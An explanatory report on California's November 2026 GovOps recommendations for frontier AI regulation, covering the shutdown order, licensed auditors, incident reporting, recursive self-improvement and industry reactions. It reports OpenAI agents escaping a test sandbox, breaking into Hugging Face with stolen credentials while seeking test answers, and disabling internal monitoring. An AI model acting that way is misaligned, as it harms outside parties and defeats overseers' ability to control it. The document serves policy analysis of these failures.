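# Reactions to California's November 2026 AI shutdown and safety recommendations

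## What did California recommend on November 18, 2026, and why?

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report on how to regulate companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees technology and purchasing for the state government, wrote the report and dated it November 16. GovOps asks the California legislature for mandatory safety standards, licensed outside auditors, faster reporting of dangerous incidents and a power to limit the use of AI to build more capable AI. It also wants state officials to have an emergency power, popularly called the "kill switch", to order a dangerous model taken offline immediately.

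None of the recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, when they return to Sacramento, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters news story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost.

The proposals matter outside California because so much of the industry is there. When Newsom commissioned the report in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. He is also offering the plan as a model for the country while he prepares for "a likely presidential run", according to Politico's account, quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026).

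### From the 2024 veto to SB 53

Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier, in September 2024. *SB 1047*, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. The bill would also have required a written safety and security protocol. *California's AI Contradiction*, from R Street, a think tank that favors limited regulation, quotes Newsom's veto message. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to strict standards that ignored where a system was used or how risky that use was.

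Newsom then convened a working group of researchers, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's advice. Legislative staff called it much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch" in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. The bill became law on September 29, 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

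SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing risk, assess their models' catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that violate it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the California Public Records Act, so the public does not see much of what the state receives.

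The veto kept the shutdown duty from becoming law. In an earlier, amended draft of SB 53, legislators asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of that draft, *SB 53*, notes that developers would not have had to keep that ability.

Much of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the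 control of its developer or user. These thresholds for harm are high, and a model can break into another company's computers without approaching them.

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53's first year, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose their reasoning and gives public bodies some ways to check it. The evidence was meant to inform later rules, and it probably arrived sooner than most legislators expected.

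### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents are software systems that use AI models and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. These agents had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the outside world. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

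OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. The company explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it ran them with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the risk, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), though Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The direct damage was modest, but people were alarmed that the agents had got past their controls and attacked an outside company on their own. In August, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", as quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

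California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI. The reason may be that the known harm at Hugging Face was to data. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists some of the events that count as a "critical safety incident" under the law, including those that cause death or bodily injury, and deception by a model that subverts its controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". GovAI adds that the public learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the AI firms' own announcements, and sees this as a sign that the mandatory reporting systems have gaps.

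### The executive order and the expert panel

Newsom signed executive order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026. He cited agents that had hacked other companies, in some instances undetected for months, apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons, and calls from within the industry for slower development and stricter regulation. He blamed the president and congressional leaders for the lack of federal action. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted for CalMatters that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the kill switch. His change of mind is less abrupt than it looks, because he had asked for evidence in 2024 and by September 2026 had documented cases of agents defeating their controls. Those cases support tighter rules on testing and containment quite directly, but they are weaker evidence for the mass-casualty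 scenarios in SB 53's definition.

The order gave GovOps until November 16 to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent auditors inside the labs of all large frontier developers for periodic audits;
- having auditors verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with auditors checking continually that it works;
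- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to take in more cases where a developer loses control of a model.

Newsom also set deadlines for implementing two laws he had signed earlier that month. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with the expertise to examine AI models for safety risks. GovOps must publish the application procedures and criteria by May 1, 2027. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity. The deadline for the registry and standards is December 1, 2027. Much of the auditing system that GovOps wants to make compulsory therefore does not exist yet.

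Newsom named four advisers on September 23 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman helped lead product work at Twitter and Google early on and later became the first White House chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and designs legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, of Stanford University, formerly advised the United States AI Safety Institute. GovOps wrote the report after consulting the four experts and the Office of Emergency Services, so the recommendations are formally the agency's, though news reports often describe them as the panel's work.

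### The state's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, the day the report was due, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If those figures are right, people judging the company did not know about most of these failures.

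According to Xinhua, the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which was written with AI in mind. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks restitution and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

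The suit and the GovOps report came out in the same week and deal with the same kind of failure. Bonta must persuade a judge before OpenAI has to change anything, whereas a company would have to obey an emergency shutdown order before a court reviewed it.

### Standards and auditors

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework. GovOps recommended that the state set minimum requirements, drawing on national and international standards for safety, security and transparency. Newsom argued for this in the press release accompanying the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), comparing federal reliance on the companies to letting a fox guard a henhouse.

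Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This requirement goes well beyond SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the GovOps recommendations, the state would license IVOs and require developers to use them, and it could revoke the license of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill.

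The difficult part is keeping auditors independent, because an auditor that a lab has chosen, and can drop, has a reason to go easy on it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs in order to keep working with them. GovOps therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself. The lab would no longer choose its auditor, though it would still pay the fee. The wording is tentative, and a bill could include licensing without state assignment.

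GovOps also suggests a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors. The money would help finance CalCompute, a planned public cloud service meant to give researchers and others fairer access to computing power.

### Incident reports

A frontier developer now has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. GovOps recommended cutting that to 48 hours for most incidents and requiring developers to report imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline would change little, because SB 53 already requires developers to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

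The wider definition of an incident may matter more than the shorter deadline. If officials were right that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53, OpenAI had no duty to report it, and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would not have created one. GovOps wants developers to report more kinds of incident, in line with Newsom's September request that the list cover the recent losses of control. But two days is often too short to establish why an agent misbehaved, so early reports would contain little detail, and the Office of Emergency Services would need staff who can tell a serious warning from a routine test failure.

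### Containment and the emergency shutdown order

Newsom had asked for advice on a kill switch. GovOps answered that a single switch would not be enough and proposed that each developer maintain a Risk Containment Protocol, a tested plan for intervening at several levels. A developer might cut a model's computing power, stop particular agents, restrict access inside the company or withdraw the model from public use. IVOs would verify the protocol, and the developer would have to demonstrate that it could shut down its models in an emergency.

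The inner levels matter because withdrawing a product from customers would not have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face case, which came from an internal test. Bonta's complaint also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A containment plan that relied on the same monitoring could fail when the company needed it.

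The emergency shutdown order is a separate proposal from the protocol, which would be the developer's own plan. The order would let state officials require a shutdown. It would take effect immediately and stay in force until a court had reviewed it. Officials could use it only in an emergency, and only if the developer "cannot or will not address" the risk. They could not use it merely because they disliked a model or thought it badly designed.

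Press accounts have described this condition loosely. The CalMatters story says that the power would apply when companies refuse to act, which leaves out a developer that is willing but unable. Politico's summary, as Political Wire quotes it, says that officials could intervene if they determined that models were "at risk of going rogue", and doesn't mention the company's failure to respond. In GovOps's version, the company normally gets the first chance to deal with the danger. A bill would have to specify fairly precisely how long that chance lasts and how officials would establish that a company could not or would not act, because the objections to the order depend heavily on these details.

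The word "cannot" also links the shutdown order to the protocol. An order achieves little if the developer has no working way to obey it, which is presumably why GovOps wants shutdown methods tested in advance. Even with a tested method, a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can stop running its own copies but cannot recall everyone else's.

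### AI that builds AI

The most forward-looking proposals deal with recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design their own more capable successors without human input. The fear is that each generation would build the next faster than people could check the results, until the developers no longer understood or controlled what they had made. In ordinary automated research, which is less extreme, a company may use AI to write code or run experiments while its own researchers choose the direction and review the work. It is hard for outsiders to tell where one becomes the other because the companies hold most of the evidence.

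GovOps therefore first recommends that developers file quarterly reports on their automated AI research, including how much computing power they devote to it. Regular figures would show whether that share was rising and how quickly, but computing power doesn't measure how much of the thinking people still do.

The legislature would also give the state standby authority to cap RSI, which officials would use only if they later decide a cap is necessary. GovOps does not recommend an immediate cap, though readers of the press release could easily miss this because Newsom's office announced "limits on AI that can develop more powerful versions of itself" in its opening lines. The caution fits the evidence from the incidents of summer 2026, in which agents escaped from tests and broke into outside systems, since none of that amounts to a model designing its successor.

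### Which companies the rules would reach

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It would take 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days to perform that many. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

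A start-up with little revenue that used investors' money to train a very large model would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Under the current law, it would have to report critical incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. A bank or retailer with billions in revenue that only used other companies' models would fall outside both categories.

The operations test measures the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as of October 2025, fell below the threshold. The US government's testing center had found those models far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better training methods could also produce more capable models with fewer operations. Legislators foresaw some of this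 and required the California Department of Technology to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions need updating.

GovOps also recommended extending the law so that outside checks begin during training and development, before a product exists. Whistleblower protection, which now covers employees, would also cover contractors and former employees, who may know as much about a lab's failures and have less to lose by reporting them.

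The press release and the report differ on who must comply. Newsom's office announced "baseline standards for all AI developers" and rules that "all AI companies must follow". GovOps addresses its recommendations to large frontier developers, the same group Newsom named in September when he asked about auditors inside labs. Read literally, the release would apply the state's new standards to a three-person start-up or a maker of scheduling software, but the report's wording would cover neither. The complaint that the plan would crush small firms is therefore much stronger against the press release than against the recommendations.

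## Who supported the recommendations, and what more did they ask for?

Advocacy groups, a specialist in AI law and organizations that promote AI model auditing endorsed the GovOps report within about a day of its release. Newsom's office gathered their statements, mostly from the social network X, and published them on November 19, 2026 in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026). The office chose which statements to include, so the collection is poor evidence of how many people in the field agreed.

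Some of the news coverage has the same limitation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) lists the governor's office as its source. The outlet's longer article, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), combines two stories from that office.

The longer article also quotes two of the four experts who advised GovOps, so their approval is hardly independent. Alondra Nelson accused big technology companies of a "cavalier attitude toward risk". Rob Reich said that the cafeteria at a frontier AI developer gets more oversight than the company's models do. His comparison leaves out SB 53, which imposes duties on developers, but it is fair about inspection. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, whereas a health inspector doesn't work from a hygiene plan that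 the cafeteria wrote.

### What the supporters praised

Jay Shooster, executive director of the advocacy group Citizen Safe AI, gave the most extravagant praise, writing that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he got the recommendations into law. Newsom has little time to do that, since he leaves office in January, and Shooster did not discuss any particular proposal. Jason Wolfe, whom the governor's office lists without an affiliation, said in a personal capacity that he strongly supported "many of the ideas" and planned to advocate for them.

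Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), called the report a "full-throated endorsement" of them. Freedman thanked Gillian Hadfield, another of the four advisers, by name. He wants state and federal governments to require IVOs to measure and address risk, and said his side would push for this. He also expected disagreements over cost, timing, logistics and the division of power between the states and Washington. Newsroom America quoted his remark that "the time for navel-gazing is over" but left out the disagreements he expected, which makes him sound more certain than he was that the requirements would pass easily.

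AVERI, a nonprofit that wants third-party auditing of frontier AI to become universal, singled out the combination of government minimum standards and independent checks on whether companies meet them. An auditor who can only compare a company's conduct with the company's own safety framework may end up confirming that it kept a weak promise. A state standard would let the auditor report that the promise itself was inadequate.

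Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praised the proposed state powers to set such standards, issue emergency orders and require companies to correct problems. His group was one of three outside organizations that formally backed SB 53 as sponsors, so part of the coalition behind the current law wants to go well beyond it. The power to require corrections deserves more attention than it has had, because officials could use it when a fault is serious but does not justify taking a model offline.

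AVERI and Woodside also welcomed changes to which companies the law covers. AVERI agreed that heavy investment in AI research and development should be enough to qualify a company as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. That would extend the law to well-funded start-ups with little revenue, and it would weaken the assurance that the rules apply only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold. The number of additional companies covered would depend on where legislators set the spending threshold.

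### Did the report ban recursive self-improvement?

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, called the report "excellent" and "tightly focused on the most important things". According to both Newsroom America articles, he said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). But GovOps asked for standby authority to cap RSI, not an immediate cap.

The outlet's word "ban" comes from Bullock's statement, which the Governor of California published. Bullock wrote that he had not expected to find "by the way we're BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" on page six, and added that he was "here for it". The capitals and the "by the way" suggest he was joking about how casually the report introduced such a large proposal. Newsroom America left out the joke and reported the ban as part of the report. Several paragraphs earlier, its longer article also mentions a "power to cap" recursive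 self-improvement, which matches the wording in the governor's November 18 press release, so the article gives two incompatible accounts.

A cap of zero would amount to a ban, so Bullock's word fits the most drastic way officials might use the power. But a ban would bind companies from the day the law took effect, whereas officials might never use a standby power. GovOps did not propose a ban on RSI, though some people may support the report because they think it did.

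AVERI kept closer to the text, agreeing that IVOs should make watching for steps toward RSI their first priority. Officials would need this monitoring before they could use a standby power sensibly.

Bullock was more cautious about the other proposals. He had expected the kill switch material to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by GovOps's description of how emergency shutdown authority should work. On a quick first read, he found the incident-reporting proposals very close to what he would have recommended, though he warned that a lot depends on the eventual wording of the law. He was also encouraged that GovOps left the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. That is also the main weakness of the auditing plan, because the auditors' independence depends heavily on those two choices.

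### Why supporters want auditors that labs do not choose

AI evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and check whether safety measures work. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in the CalMatters article *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditing firm has four clients that each provide a quarter of its income. After a harsh report, a client could decide not to renew its contract, and the firm would lose a quarter of its income. A lenient report costs the firm nothing unless something later goes wrong. The client can also look for an auditor with easier tests.

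In October, Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" on evaluators to the California Senate, as quoted in Lost Coast Outpost. The pressure concerned future access, which an evaluator can lose even if the labs don't pay it. Paying auditors from a public fund would therefore leave much of the pressure in place as long as the labs could still decide who gets access. Saurous spoke before GovOps published its report, so the testimony supports the diagnosis but should not count as an endorsement of the remedy.

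METR's own history shows how much a lab can control when access is voluntary. METR said in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose what it found, so it could advise the companies but couldn't warn anyone else.

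GovOps suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to labs. A lab would still pay its auditor, but it would have much less influence because it could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work or replace a strict one.

Auditors would still face some pressure from both labs and the state. They need a lab's staff to provide documents, explain systems and set up access to models, and an uncooperative lab can delay all of this. They would also depend on the state for work, so officials who wanted a particular result could favor the firms likely to deliver it. Legislators could reduce the delays by specifying what access a lab must give, and the favoritism by requiring that auditors be chosen at random from a list of qualified firms.

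How auditors are assigned matters more if they work inside the labs. Woodside listed "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the report's merits. Such evaluators would see how a company trains and uses its models from day to day, including the internal tests in which the Hugging Face attack began. But after months beside a company's staff, they may find it harder to write a damaging report, particularly if the company can end the arrangement.

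Support for stronger auditors was growing before the GovOps report. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, Johnson reported. That month, State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, gave the closing remarks when a new evaluation group introduced itself to United Nations officials in New York. He urged countries and leading AI companies to set up standards committees, partly to help evaluators do their jobs properly.

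Many of these supporters would benefit from compulsory audits, which would bring work and influence to evaluators and the organizations that promote them. That doesn't make their argument about how auditors are selected wrong, and a lab that picks its own auditor has a more obvious interest in the result. But legislators have reason to ask for evidence that audits catch dangers as well as that auditors are independent.

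Curi (2026) reported for Axios in September, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics presumably fear that these evaluators would be too quick to find danger. Having the state assign evaluators would do little about that if most qualified people came from the same circles, so the licensing rules would have to define independence from causes and donors as well as from AI companies.

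### Can auditors keep up?

Even fully independent auditors might fall behind. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power were putting pressure on the people who evaluate frontier models, and that the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American) that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

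GovOps would add to the workload by requiring checks throughout training, development and deployment. Licensing can establish that auditors are competent by current standards, but it can't supply tests that researchers haven't yet invented. The proposed surcharge on audit fees might help pay for computing, because California plans to use CalCompute for safety testing as well as research, but it would do less about the shortage of good tests. AVERI wants to put RSI first, which makes practical sense because a small workforce can't check everything.

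### Supporters who want faster action, and critics who want more

Several supporters worried about delay. AVERI wrote that frontier AI "is not waiting on the legislative calendar" and asked Newsom to call a special session or use powers he already has. Newsroom America reported that Woodside urged Newsom and the legislature to act now. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the recommendations a starting point and promised to move quickly in January.

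Other safety advocates object to relying on evaluations at all. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay that predates the GovOps report, starts from leading AI experts' 2023 warning about the risk of human extinction. Those experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is, how to define AI with general human-level abilities, when it might arrive and how to make it safe. The essay concludes that this disagreement calls for caution, that companies should not be allowed to pursue research that risks killing everyone, and that any company that wants to continue should carry the burden of proof.

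GovOps puts much of that burden on the state, because officials would have to justify a cap on RSI or an emergency shutdown before ordering either. Someone who accepts the essay's argument would find these powers too weak, since they let the most dangerous research continue until the state finds a reason to stop it.

A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replied that the essay overstates its case but makes important points that people seldom discuss. The commenter also worried that a model that passes its tests can do harm by making everyone complacent. Evaluators often like their work, the commenter wrote, because just explaining facts seems cooperative, while regulation and campaigning can cause conflict. But if their reassuring findings leave powerful people less afraid of AI than they should be, those people may later regret having listened.

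The Hugging Face attack happened during a safety test and made legislators and the public more alarmed, so evaluations do not always make people complacent. But the danger also reached another company through that test, which supports the critics' point that developers may discover what a model can do only when it is too late. The GovOps plan partly addresses the critics' concerns, because its standards, corrective orders and containment protocols would give a bad test result consequences that a voluntary evaluation lacks. It does not require a developer to prove that a model will be safe before training it, which is the requirement that matters most to these critics.

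## How did AI companies and their trade groups respond?

Anthropic responded briefly and favorably to the GovOps report. News searches up to December 5, 2026 found no comparable response from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI had said much more in October, when each sent Newsom recommendations while GovOps was still preparing its own. Both accepted that a developer should be able to shut down its models. Anthropic also wanted the state to be able to force a pause through the courts, which OpenAI did not support. GovOps went further than either company is known to have asked, proposing an order that would bind a developer before any judge reviewed it.

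### Anthropic's position before the report

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic was still the only major AI company that had publicly supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Anthropic would have preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations", but it conceded that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In its endorsement of the bill, Anthropic also argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. It would therefore find it awkward to complain that California is revisiting SB 53 after only a year.

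By June 2026, Anthropic was proposing rules for more companies than SB 53 fully covers. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 53's computing threshold is ten times higher. A cluster of 10,000 chips that would take about 116 days to reach it would pass Anthropic's in under 12. The spending test would also cover well-funded developers with hardly any customers, which SB 53 exempts from its heavier duties. Anthropic is large enough to be covered either way, so the broader rules would add little to its own burden while covering some of its competitors. The change also makes sense for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales.

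Anthropic responded to Newsom's September executive order in a letter to him dated October 15. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, reported for Reuters that the letter echoed the company's earlier policy proposals and that a spokesperson had confirmed it was authentic. Anthropic's central request was to let the government seek a court order blocking any model that reviewers judged a "serious risk".

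Politico first reported the letter from Anthropic, and *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes its account. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would take their findings to the state attorney general, who could ask a court for a pause if catastrophic harm looked likely to follow soon. The court could bar the company from releasing the model, using it internally or doing further work on it. Anthropic also wanted outside auditors working inside the leading companies, and public risk reports from large developers at least every six months.

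Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly. But it warned that requiring kill switches for whole models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance", and preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer's access. GovOps came to much the same view a month later, and its Risk Containment Protocol includes partial measures of this kind.

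Narrow steps suit a company with paying customers because the service keeps running for the customers they don't target. They also favor companies that keep their models on computers they control, because a developer that has published its model's weights has no account to close when somebody misuses a copy. Rules built around targeted intervention would be much easier for Anthropic to meet than for a competitor that publishes its weights.

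### Court first or shutdown first

Anthropic and GovOps disagree about timing and about who has to go to court. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) describes the state's trigger as an imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain.

| | Anthropic's letter, October 15 | GovOps report, November 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attorney general sees a near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Officials see an imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain |
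| First move | The attorney general asks a court for an order | State officials order the shutdown themselves |
| Until a judge rules | The model can keep running unless the developer stops it | The model stays offline |
| In court | The state must persuade the judge to stop the model | The judge reviews an order that is already in force |

If an evaluator concludes on a Friday evening that a model is helping someone attack a power grid, the developer may disagree and leave the model online. Under Anthropic's procedure, the evaluator would alert the attorney general, whose lawyers would write an application and look for a judge. Judges can rule on urgent requests within hours, but the developer may keep running the model until one does. Under the GovOps procedure, officials could order the model offline that evening, and the developer would then be hoping for a quick hearing.

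How much those hours matter depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless shutdown costs customers $2 million an hour (C) and a real emergency does $100 million of damage an hour (H). Shutting down first is cheaper on average if the chance that officials are right is above C / (C + H), which here is 2/102, or about 2 percent. If the danger would do only $3 million of damage an hour, officials would need to be at least 40 percent sure. The calculation favors GovOps for fast, very destructive threats and strengthens Anthropic's case for moderate ones. It assumes that officials estimate the danger honestly and competently, and checking that is a large part of a judge's job.

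Who bears the burden of proof is a separate choice from when a judge reviews the order. In Anthropic's procedure the state bears it, because a judge who isn't convinced can refuse the order. When a judge reviews an emergency shutdown order, the model is already offline, and a bill could require either the state to justify the order or the developer to show that it was mistaken. Legislators could let an emergency order take effect immediately and still require the state to go to court within a day and prove its case. A company would then have much less to object to, although its model would still be offline until the hearing.

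Anthropic's procedure would also let the state intervene in some situations that the emergency shutdown order would not. According to Politico, a court could halt further work on a model, and the attorney general would not first have to show that the developer had failed to act. This suits dangers that build slowly. If an audit found that a model under development was getting steadily better at designing pathogens, officials might struggle to call the danger imminent, and a few days in court would make little difference. Legislators could adopt both procedures, using the courts for slow dangers and reserving the emergency order for fast ones.

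The phrase "catastrophic harm" could narrow Anthropic's proposal considerably, however. In its June framework, the company recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, which sets high thresholds for casualties and property damage. If the phrase has the same meaning in the letter, the attorney general could not have obtained an order over an attack like the one on Hugging Face unless there was reason to expect something far worse. The letter's most quoted sentence refers to "serious risk", which sounds like a lower threshold. Legislators who based a bill on Anthropic's proposal would have to choose between the two standards.

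In June 2026, Rozen reports, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, citing national security. Anthropic complied at once, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order. That episode may help explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved early. The company's plans to go public may also be a factor, since investors would presumably worry about a product that officials could take offline overnight.

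### What Anthropic said after November 18

Responding to the report, Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged to see progress on issues like the independent evaluation of AI models, Lost Coast Outpost reported on November 19. This approval of the general direction does not necessarily mean that Anthropic accepts the emergency shutdown order. The October letter remains a much better guide to the company's views on shutdowns.

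Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic in August 2026, according to San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). Before that, he was one of three leaders of the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), whose advice SB 53 followed. He now speaks for a company that the new rules would regulate, so his encouragement shouldn't count as an outside expert's endorsement.

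His comment about evaluation is consistent with the letter, but Anthropic and the state would protect auditors in different ways. Anthropic wants developers to pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors directly, whereas GovOps focused on who chooses the auditor. The two ideas complement each other, and a bill could include both.

### OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53

OpenAI opposed SB 53 while legislators were considering it. On August 11, 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about letting companies satisfy state law through international and federal safety frameworks. Lehane opened the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), by thanking Newsom's administration for supporting the technology sector and pointing out that AI was adding billions of dollars to the state's budget.

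Within a year, OpenAI was treating California's SB 53 as a model for federal law. Its June 2026 policy blueprint proposed a national framework based on SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A strengthened CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, would enforce the framework. OpenAI made this proposal before the Hugging Face attack.

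On August 21, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. In November, GovOps similarly recommended outside checks before a product exists.

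OpenAI defined reportable incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. An agent that switched off its own developer's internal monitoring would not, because no third party is involved. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had been able to switch off such monitoring. The proposed cybersecurity rules might make this behavior less common, but they would not require developers to tell the state when it happens. GovOps asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents. If legislators used OpenAI's wording instead, many losses of control would go unreported.

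Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's request went against the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules. OpenAI said it was trying to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", but an expert told the magazine that preventing harm may have been only part of its intention. Rules can protect a large company from smaller competitors, because it can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. OpenAI had also just admitted to a serious failure, which gave it an immediate reason to look cooperative. The amendments may still be good, but these motives are a reason to check which duties OpenAI left out.

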